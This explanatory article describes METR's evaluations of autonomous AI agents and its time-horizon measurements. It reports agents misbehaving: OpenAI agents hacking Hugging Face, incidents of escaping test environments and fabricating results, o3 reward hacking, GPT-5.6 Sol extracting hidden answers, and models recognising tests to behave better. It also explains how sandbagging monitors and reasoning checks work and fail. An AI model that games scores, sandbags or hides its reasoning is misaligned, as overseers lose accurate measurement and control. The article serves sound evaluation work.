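# METR's evaluation reports on autonomous AI agents and what they establish about real-world risk

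## What METR is and what kinds of report it publishes

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, assesses the companies that develop them, and investigates incidents in which agents misbehaved. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. METR describes its purpose as understanding whether the developers of the most advanced agents "are on track to lose control of them", and it publishes its findings for governments, companies and the public.

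### History and funding

METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another AI safety nonprofit. Its earliest listed evaluation, from March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC. On 4 December, it announced its new name and its separation from ARC as an independent nonprofit.

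A week after announcing the plan to leave, the team published a description of "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain measured capabilities. By February 2025, METR had listed safety policies for advanced AI from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such policies require someone to measure capabilities, which gives developers a continuing reason to want an outside evaluator.

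In its first years, METR mostly measured what agents could do. It has since also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessment as a new line of work, meant to produce regular assessments of the industry.

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

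### Who relies on METR

Developers cite METR when they release models. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic named it among the outside evaluators that had tested the model before launch. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) stated that the model remained far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. METR (2026) made a more limited claim in its summary for the same system card. It wrote that it had collected evidence about the model's abilities in AI research and development (AI R&D), but had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but METR's name in a launch announcement does not mean that METR certified the model.

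Legislators and journalists also use METR as a source. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Five weeks later AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, citing an analysis by "an independent monitoring group". The group was METR, and the analysis was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

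METR's best-known product is a chart of the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). According to Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted it endlessly, and an engineer at Google DeepMind called it many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review observed that people had often misread the original chart because its measures are complex.

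This reliance is partly due to METR's access. It has seen models before release, read their unedited reasoning and learned of incidents inside the companies, which few outsiders get to do. But in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

### What happens when an agent runs

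Most of METR's evidence comes from watching agents work on tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein described a coding task of medium difficulty. The agent receives a CSV file (a table in plain text) with perhaps 50 or 100 rows and has to write a 20- or 30-line script to process the data in a certain way. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes, and someone more junior perhaps 15 to 30 minutes.

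Suppose the file lists a shop's orders and the task is to total the sales for each month. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the file by itself. The scaffold, which METR also calls a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes some reasoning, such as that it should look at the columns before writing any code, and then a command to print the first few lines of the file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model receives next.

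The model's input now shows a column for dates and one for prices. The model writes a script, and the scaffold runs it and returns an error message, because some rows put the day before the month and others put the month first. The model reasons about the error, changes the script, has the scaffold run it again, checks one month's total against the raw rows and submits its answer. The scaffold then ends the loop.

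A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before each action. The transcript is the record of the whole run, including every command and output and, where available, the chain of thought. The agent is the model and scaffold together, so a test result applies to the pair. The same model may do worse in a scaffold that cuts off long outputs or allows too few steps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside assessors access to the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its own scaffold, Codex.

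A score on the shop task would show only whether the monthly totals were right. The transcript also shows how the agent arrived at them. In one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR found that the model had extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. The chain of thought can add evidence about why an agent took such a step, if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, gives some support for this condition. It reports that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work.

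Agents in late 2026 can handle far larger jobs than a CSV script. One early tester used Claude Opus 5.5 to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and Anthropic says this would have taken an engineering team weeks. Agents are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

### Capability, propensity and risk

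Capability is what a model can do when it tries. For example, an agent might work inside a company's computer network where one server has a security flaw. If someone equips the agent well and tells it to break in, and it finds the flaw and gets through, it has the capability to break into that server.

Suppose next that nobody mentions breaking in. The agent is asked to repair a program that needs a file from the server, but the server denies it access. The agent might report that it is stuck, or it might use the flaw to take the file. If it often takes the file, it has a propensity to break in. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, so an agent that breaks in when a deadline is near and the only honest answer is that it failed may never do so on a job it can finish by permitted means.

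Whether anyone comes to harm depends on where the agent is running and how closely people monitor it. The agent can do more harm if the server holds a hospital's patient records than if it holds invented data in a sealed test network. Harm is also more likely if nobody reads the agent's transcript until the following week than if someone reads it as the agent works and can stop it. Risk is how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be, given what the agent can do, what it tends to do and its surroundings.

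Each of the three can be present without the others. An agent with the capability but no propensity is still dangerous if someone orders the break-in. If it has the propensity without the capability, its failed attempts are harmless in themselves but a sign that the next, more capable model may succeed. Only inability is enough by itself to rule out a break-in, whatever the agent's tendencies. METR gave a similar reason for concentrating on capability in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. It considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, and expected alignment (roughly, whether models pursue what their developers intend) to matter more as capabilities improve.

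### Four kinds of report

METR publishes four main kinds of work. Evaluations of a single model mainly concern capability, as does research on measurement, most of which supplies methods for those evaluations. Investigations of incidents mainly concern propensity, and assessments of a developer mainly concern risk.

| Kind of report | Question METR tries to answer | Bears chiefly on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
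| Evaluation of one model | What can this model do? | Capability | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026; METR on Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 |
| Research on measurement | How can anyone measure what agents do, and how fast is it changing? | Capability | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, March 2025; Kinniment and colleagues, 20 November 2026 |
| Assessment of a developer | How much danger arises from a company's models, given how it uses and guards them? | Risk | METR on AI R&D at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 |
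| Investigation of an incident | What did the agents do, and why? | Propensity | METR on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 26 August 2026 |

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. It worked with the developer on twelve of them and produced the other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. The evaluations are often quick. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties, so the evaluation is not evidence that Opus 5.5 is trustworthy.

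METR's reports may not give a precise answer even about capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate the work of leading research projects that last several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on the general trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. In the autumn, METR (2026) reached a similar view of a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely, with some uncertainty, to fully automate AI R&D.

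METR's research on measurement develops the tools for evaluating models. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed as a common scale for comparing models. It is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Rein explains the need for it by pointing to a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. New models do badly on a benchmark, but once later ones get nearly everything right, it is no longer informative and researchers move to a harder one. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore meant judging results from different tests by impression. METR has also begun to build tests of monitoring, in which one system has to catch an agent that is secretly doing a side task.

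An assessment of a developer covers the models that the company uses internally, before or without public release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released, in which case testing them at launch is too late. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To assess risk, it examined what the agents there were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed against the companies' safeguards. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

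Some assessments are narrower. METR staff have spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic, and later OpenAI, used to monitor their own agents. METR also reviews what developers write about their own risks, which it first did for an Anthropic pilot report in October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but it doubted a step in the reasoning because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

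METR's investigations examine incidents that have already happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped test environments or fabricated results. Transcripts can show what an agent did in such a case, but METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why.

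## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

A time horizon measures an agent's ability as a length of human work. To calculate one, METR needs tasks that range from very easy to very hard, and the time a skilled person takes to complete each one. Any error in these times directly affects the result. If METR rates a task at four hours but a typical professional needs only two, an agent that completes it gets credit for twice the work.

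### The three task sets

The first version of the test, which METR now calls Time Horizon 1.0, contained 170 tasks from three sets. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes how METR built the test.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the person or model picks the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md", which takes people about three seconds. METR wrote SWAA because its other tasks took people at least a minute, and early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed all of those. The shorter tasks let METR extend its chart back to 2019. The researchers wrote them without running any model on them, to avoid tailoring them to what models could do.

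HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They range in length from one minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent receives example files showing the same data in two formats. It has to infer the rules for converting one format into the other and write a script that does the conversion.

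RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, and METR counts each as eight hours of work. In one, the agent receives a script that trains a language model further on new examples, and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score depends on how long the improved script takes to train the model on 1,000 examples.

Few tasks take between 30 seconds, where SWAA ends, and four minutes, where most of HCAST begins, so METR cannot measure time horizons in that range well. Many tasks are also variants of one another, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 families of related tasks in the current suite, with 1 to 20 tasks each. An agent that can make one crossword can probably make the next, so the suite provides less independent evidence than the same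 number of unrelated tasks would.

### Self-contained tasks with automatic scoring

METR wants tasks that a capable outsider can do from the instructions alone. An HCAST task has written instructions, usually no longer than a few paragraphs, and starting materials such as code or data, so people and agents can start with the same information. A program scores the finished work between 0 and 1, and where partial marks are possible, METR sets a threshold for success. Because the scoring is automatic, METR can run an agent on every task several times without paying someone to grade each attempt.

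These requirements exclude much of what professionals do, so the tasks are less messy than most real work. Because a program must be able to identify a good answer, few tasks depend on taste or judgement. No task in the original suite involves working with or against other agents, and a single mistake ruins the attempt in very few of them.

A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR explains on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could each take a few. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

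METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, by accident or on purpose. It also checked that someone could complete each of the original tasks. Its own staff did some of these checks, under conditions too loose to count as timed attempts.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST that had passed its quality checks since the first paper, removed 15, and revised the definition or human time of another 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, because the newest models were completing most of the old suite. According to Newsroom America, METR again added far longer tasks in November 2026.

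### How METR times people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to give them tasks in their own field.

On an HCAST task, each person gets the same instructions and computing environment as the agent. METR records the screen and sound to prevent cheating and does not allow AI tools. It pays people for up to eight hours on a task, with a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than others. The scoring program determines whether each attempt succeeded.

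The human times include more than problem-solving, and for short tasks especially, they partly measure how long it takes to get started. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, people spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known.

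SWAA needs a different procedure because even a few seconds of overhead would be longer than a two-second task. METR employees answer the questions in a purpose-built web application, and the timer stops when they choose an answer. On RE-Bench, people work for eight hours and try to get the best score they can, so METR does not measure a completion time. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours. Participants were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the standard that agents have to meet.

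METR averages the successful completion times on a task using the geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root. Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 9 hours. The cube root of their product, 72, is about 4.2, so METR would rate the task at 4.2 hours. The arithmetic mean would be 5 hours. If the slowest person had needed 18 hours, the arithmetic mean would rise to 8 hours, but the geometric mean only to 5.2.

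Kwa and colleagues averaged people's times with the geometric mean because a few people tend to take several times as long as the rest. The geometric mean also predicts agents' success better. Nine months after the original paper, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimated that using the arithmetic mean instead would raise the averages by about 25%. That would lengthen time horizons, because an agent with the same successes and failures would get credit for longer tasks.

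### Tasks without a measured time

If nobody completes a task under timed conditions, or METR does not trust the times it has, it estimates how long the task takes people. It may base the estimate on an expert's judgement, the times for similar tasks, or how long someone took when testing the task for faults.

Estimated times have become more common as the suite has grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* lists 21, covering about one task in eight, all in HCAST. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The remaining tasks typically had about four human attempts each, including failures, so a measured time may come from only two or three people.

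Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which are the ones most needed to test the strongest models. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.0, and for 5 of 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave this shortage as one reason not to take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR and considers its benchmarks among the best available.

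Estimates of how long a task takes can be far off, as a small check in the original paper suggests. METR timed its contractors on repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated repair times. Four repairs that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two others, estimated at between one and four hours, took between two and three. Part of the discrepancy arises because the annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code a little. Because the estimates were not METR's own and no task in the check was as long as a working day, the check doesn't show whether METR's figures for the longest tasks are too high or too low.

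### What happens to failed attempts

METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. In the original paper, 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, as did 236 of 249 on SWAA. Excluding failed attempts therefore hardly matters for the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds, but it removes almost half the evidence on the longer tasks.

Suppose two more people had tried the task in the earlier example, and both had given up after 8 hours. METR would still rate it at 4.2 hours, yet both attempts suggest that the task can take more than 8. Even if both people had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all five times would be about 5.4 hours, and if each had needed 16 hours, it would be about 7.1. Survival analysis can use such incomplete times. Its name comes from medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that they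 survived at least that long.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Estimating how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts per task than METR could pay for. They also thought that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the task's field. METR's payments made this worse, because a contractor could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting an easier one.

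METR accepts that the choice makes tasks look shorter, and so makes models look weaker. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. When METR calculated a time horizon for the people in the same way as for a model, the result was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them for up to eight. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the incentives.

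The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much people's motivation matters when models are compared directly with the people METR timed. The post uses a different measure from METR's, based on where the success rates of model and humans cross. The 444 billion minutes meant that Claude Opus 4.5 had more or less caught up with METR's contractors, whom the post describes as poorly motivated. When the post assumed that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure fell to 35.9 minutes. METR's own time horizon would not change as much. Better pay could move it in either direction, since people would work faster but would also persist on tasks they now abandon, which would add more long times to the average.

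METR treats each human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another LessWrong post, from November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for failed attempts, the small number of people per task and the tasks whose human times are estimates. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, so a model with a time horizon of 5 hours would have one of roughly 6.4 to 7.4 hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. If all of METR's human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

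### Who the people are and what they know

A model's time horizon depends on the skill of the people METR timed. METR's contractors are probably better than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times and therefore the time horizons. Kwa notes that the best engineers, such as those at leading AI companies, would be faster still. If METR had timed them instead, every model's time horizon would be shorter.

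Familiarity with the work can affect how long a task takes more than skill does. METR timed outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code on a handful of real problems from one of its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a program failed because it tried to save a chart in a folder that did not exist. A maintainer fixed this in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both repairs received full marks. The agents' success rates on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

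The comparison covers too few problems to give a reliable ratio, and METR designs its test tasks to need much less background knowledge. Still, METR says its human times are probably longer than experts would need for equivalent work in their usual jobs, which makes its time horizons longer too. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, which fairly describes what it measured.

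### Which tasks get into the suite

The choice of tasks can raise or lower the measured time horizon. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years. If such tasks are unusually hard for models compared with other work of the same length, choosing them lowers time horizons. However, companies train models extensively on problems that a program can grade, and METR's tasks are of this kind, so models may do better on them than on other work that takes people just as long.

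When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these differences mainly to the change in tasks and to chance. It had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Nearly all the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

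### Why the growth rate is less sensitive

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, because a doubling time depends on the ratio between models' time horizons. If one model has a time horizon of 1 hour and a later one has 4 hours, the time horizon has doubled twice. Raising both by 40% gives 1.4 and 5.6 hours, which is still two doublings. METR could therefore be right about how quickly models improve even if its time horizons were all too high or too low by the same proportion.

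This protection fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Such an error would have to be large to matter over the whole period since 2019. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or some 13 doublings. If the human times were correct for the shortest tasks and twice too long for the longest, they would add only about one doubling. But recent models cover a much smaller part of that range, and their results depend on the long tasks. METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

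ErnestScribbler identified another possible error of this kind. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

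## Running the model and scoring its attempts

Once METR has its tasks and human times, it runs the model and decides which attempts count as successes. The result can be too low if METR equipped the model badly or the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), and too high if the model cheated and nobody noticed. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could change from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending only on how METR treated cheating.

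### From access to a final score

METR first sets up access to the model. If the model is unreleased, METR has to control who can use it and work around unfamiliar behaviour in the connection to the developer's servers. If the model is openly published, METR needs a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copies of the data, because most of the tasks are private.

METR next does elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance before measuring it. METR tries the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes anything that makes the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, a model might solve a problem but submit the answer in a form the scaffold does not recognise. The dev set is separate from the scored tasks because adjusting the setup on those could make it suit them unusually well, and the score would then be too high.

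METR then runs the model six times on each task in the larger "test set", because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each run starts afresh and ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs repair, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day.

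A program scores each attempt, and METR then checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. If an attempt passed because the model clearly cheated, METR normally re-scores it as a failure.

### How much the setup matters

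In January 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, the testing platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). To measure the effect of the switch, METR compared five models' results on its original tasks under both platforms.

| Model | Time horizon under Vivaria | Time horizon under Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
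| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Some of these differences are due to chance, since a second set of runs on the same platform would also have changed the results slightly. METR therefore compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored higher under Vivaria by more than chance would easily explain, which METR considers reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed by more than o3's, but its task scores did not differ reliably between the platforms. A time horizon of two or three hours depends heavily on a small number of long tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it a lot.

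METR also ran three models on the enlarged set of 228 tasks under both platforms, and the differences almost disappeared. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. Switching between two competent setups therefore seems to matter less than the choice of tasks, though it can still shift an individual model's result by a third.

The choice of scaffold can have a larger effect. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, runs only the basic loop of action and result. Triframe adds a second agent that advises on strategy before every action. Developers also sell their own scaffolds for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and found that neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds.

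In November 2025, METR had found a much bigger difference when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's main scaffold. METR estimated it at under an hour with Codex, although it could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working than METR's tasks require. Someone who tested the model only in Codex would have badly underestimated what it could do on those tasks. A scaffold that METR has not tried might also do better than METR's own.

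A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had given any earlier model. To check whether this limit lowered the result, METR calculated what the model's time horizon would have been with smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. Raising the budget beyond 5 million tokens increased the time horizon only modestly, so a limit above 32 million would probably not have changed the result much.

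Faulty tasks can lower the score as well. METR read many failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some had failed because the task was ambiguous or assumed a tool the agent did not have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models did not change. METR warns that this correction is biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs, while faults that make a task too easy would show up in successful ones.

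### Checking for sandbagging

A well-equipped model might still do badly on purpose, for example if it inferred that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Deliberate and genuine failures are scored the same way, so METR needs other evidence to tell them apart.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it used an AI system to read the model's chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and uncovered many cases of cheating. Failing convincingly on a long task takes some planning, and a reader of the model's reasoning has a good chance of noticing this if the model plans in words.

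But METR can only read those plans if the model writes them down. If a developer had penalised the model in training for writing suspicious thoughts, it might have learned to leave them out. METR does not control the training, so it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". Lucas Sato of METR said in a discussion on LessWrong that METR had removed the checklist's specific wording and some details from the published GPT-5 report, but that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

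METR did publish a summary of the assurances that OpenAI gave three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, which addresses the risk that METR had equipped the model poorly. It also said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. Finally, it said the measured capabilities fitted the trend it expected from the computing power used in training; a score well below that trend would have been suspicious.

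OpenAI also gave assurances about the model's opportunities to tamper with evidence inside the company. It stated that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed all of OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them, so its confidence that the model was not sandbagging depended partly on trusting OpenAI.

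The checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also show that METR sometimes has little reasoning to read. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 31 of them from RE-Bench, its set of machine learning research problems. The rest came from scenarios in which a model could misbehave or had to devise a strategy for subverting oversight. An automated monitor searched 51 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, and staff read the other 30. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms.

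In an earlier test, the monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Some of the model's reasoning also contained odd wording that was hard to interpret. METR called its evidence against sandbagging weak and wrote that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be". But the model's scores on other benchmarks and METR's own impressions from using it agreed with the measured time horizon, which made a large hidden ability less likely.

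### How evaluation awareness weakens the checks

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can distinguish a test from ordinary work. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do so fairly easily with METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the three months to February of that year, stated more broadly that AI systems typically recognize tests, can choose to behave better during them, and do so.

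This ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, weakens each of METR's checks. Agreement between several benchmarks is less reassuring if the model recognises all of them as tests, as is a clean chain of thought if the model expects the evaluator to read it. The developer's assurances are also less useful, because if the model behaved the same way in the company's own tests, the company could truthfully report that it knew of no contradictory evidence.

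Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning, but the results are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In 16% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of its predecessor GPT-5.5. The lower figure could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests, or that it mentions them less often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* called the second possibility far scarier.

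OpenAI measured "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This is broader than recognising a test, since a model can think about grading in any setting. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more often than GPT-5.5, so Apollo's lower figure is not good evidence that the newer model reasoned less about how its work would be judged.

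Apollo also tested directly for sandbagging. In one test, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy did not fall. In another, the model completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Both findings are evidence against skilful, targeted sandbagging by this model, at least in short tests like these.

Evaluators who read a model's reasoning also need to know whether the model can keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI tested a related ability by telling models how to write their chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Reading the reasoning is probably still useful, since both rates are low, but it may not remain so if compliance keeps rising.

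METR has considered testing models in simulations too realistic for them to recognise as simulations, though it is unsure whether this is feasible. It is also exploring probes, which are used to look for signs in a model's internal activity, instead of its words, that it is aware of being evaluated.

### How METR finds cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. For example, an agent might change the program that scores its work or find a stored copy of the correct answer.

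METR encountered this repeatedly in 2025, especially with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the largest of METR's task sets. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, and on one task there o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because the agent could see the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolds.

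METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, where scores have no fixed maximum, it inspected runs with implausibly high scores. On HCAST, where the highest possible score is 1, it used another language model to look for suspicious behaviour. Both methods produced many false alarms, so people checked the results. METR then applied both methods to the same runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught two cases of cheating, the language model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. Since each method missed cases that the other found, METR warned that its counts might be far too low.

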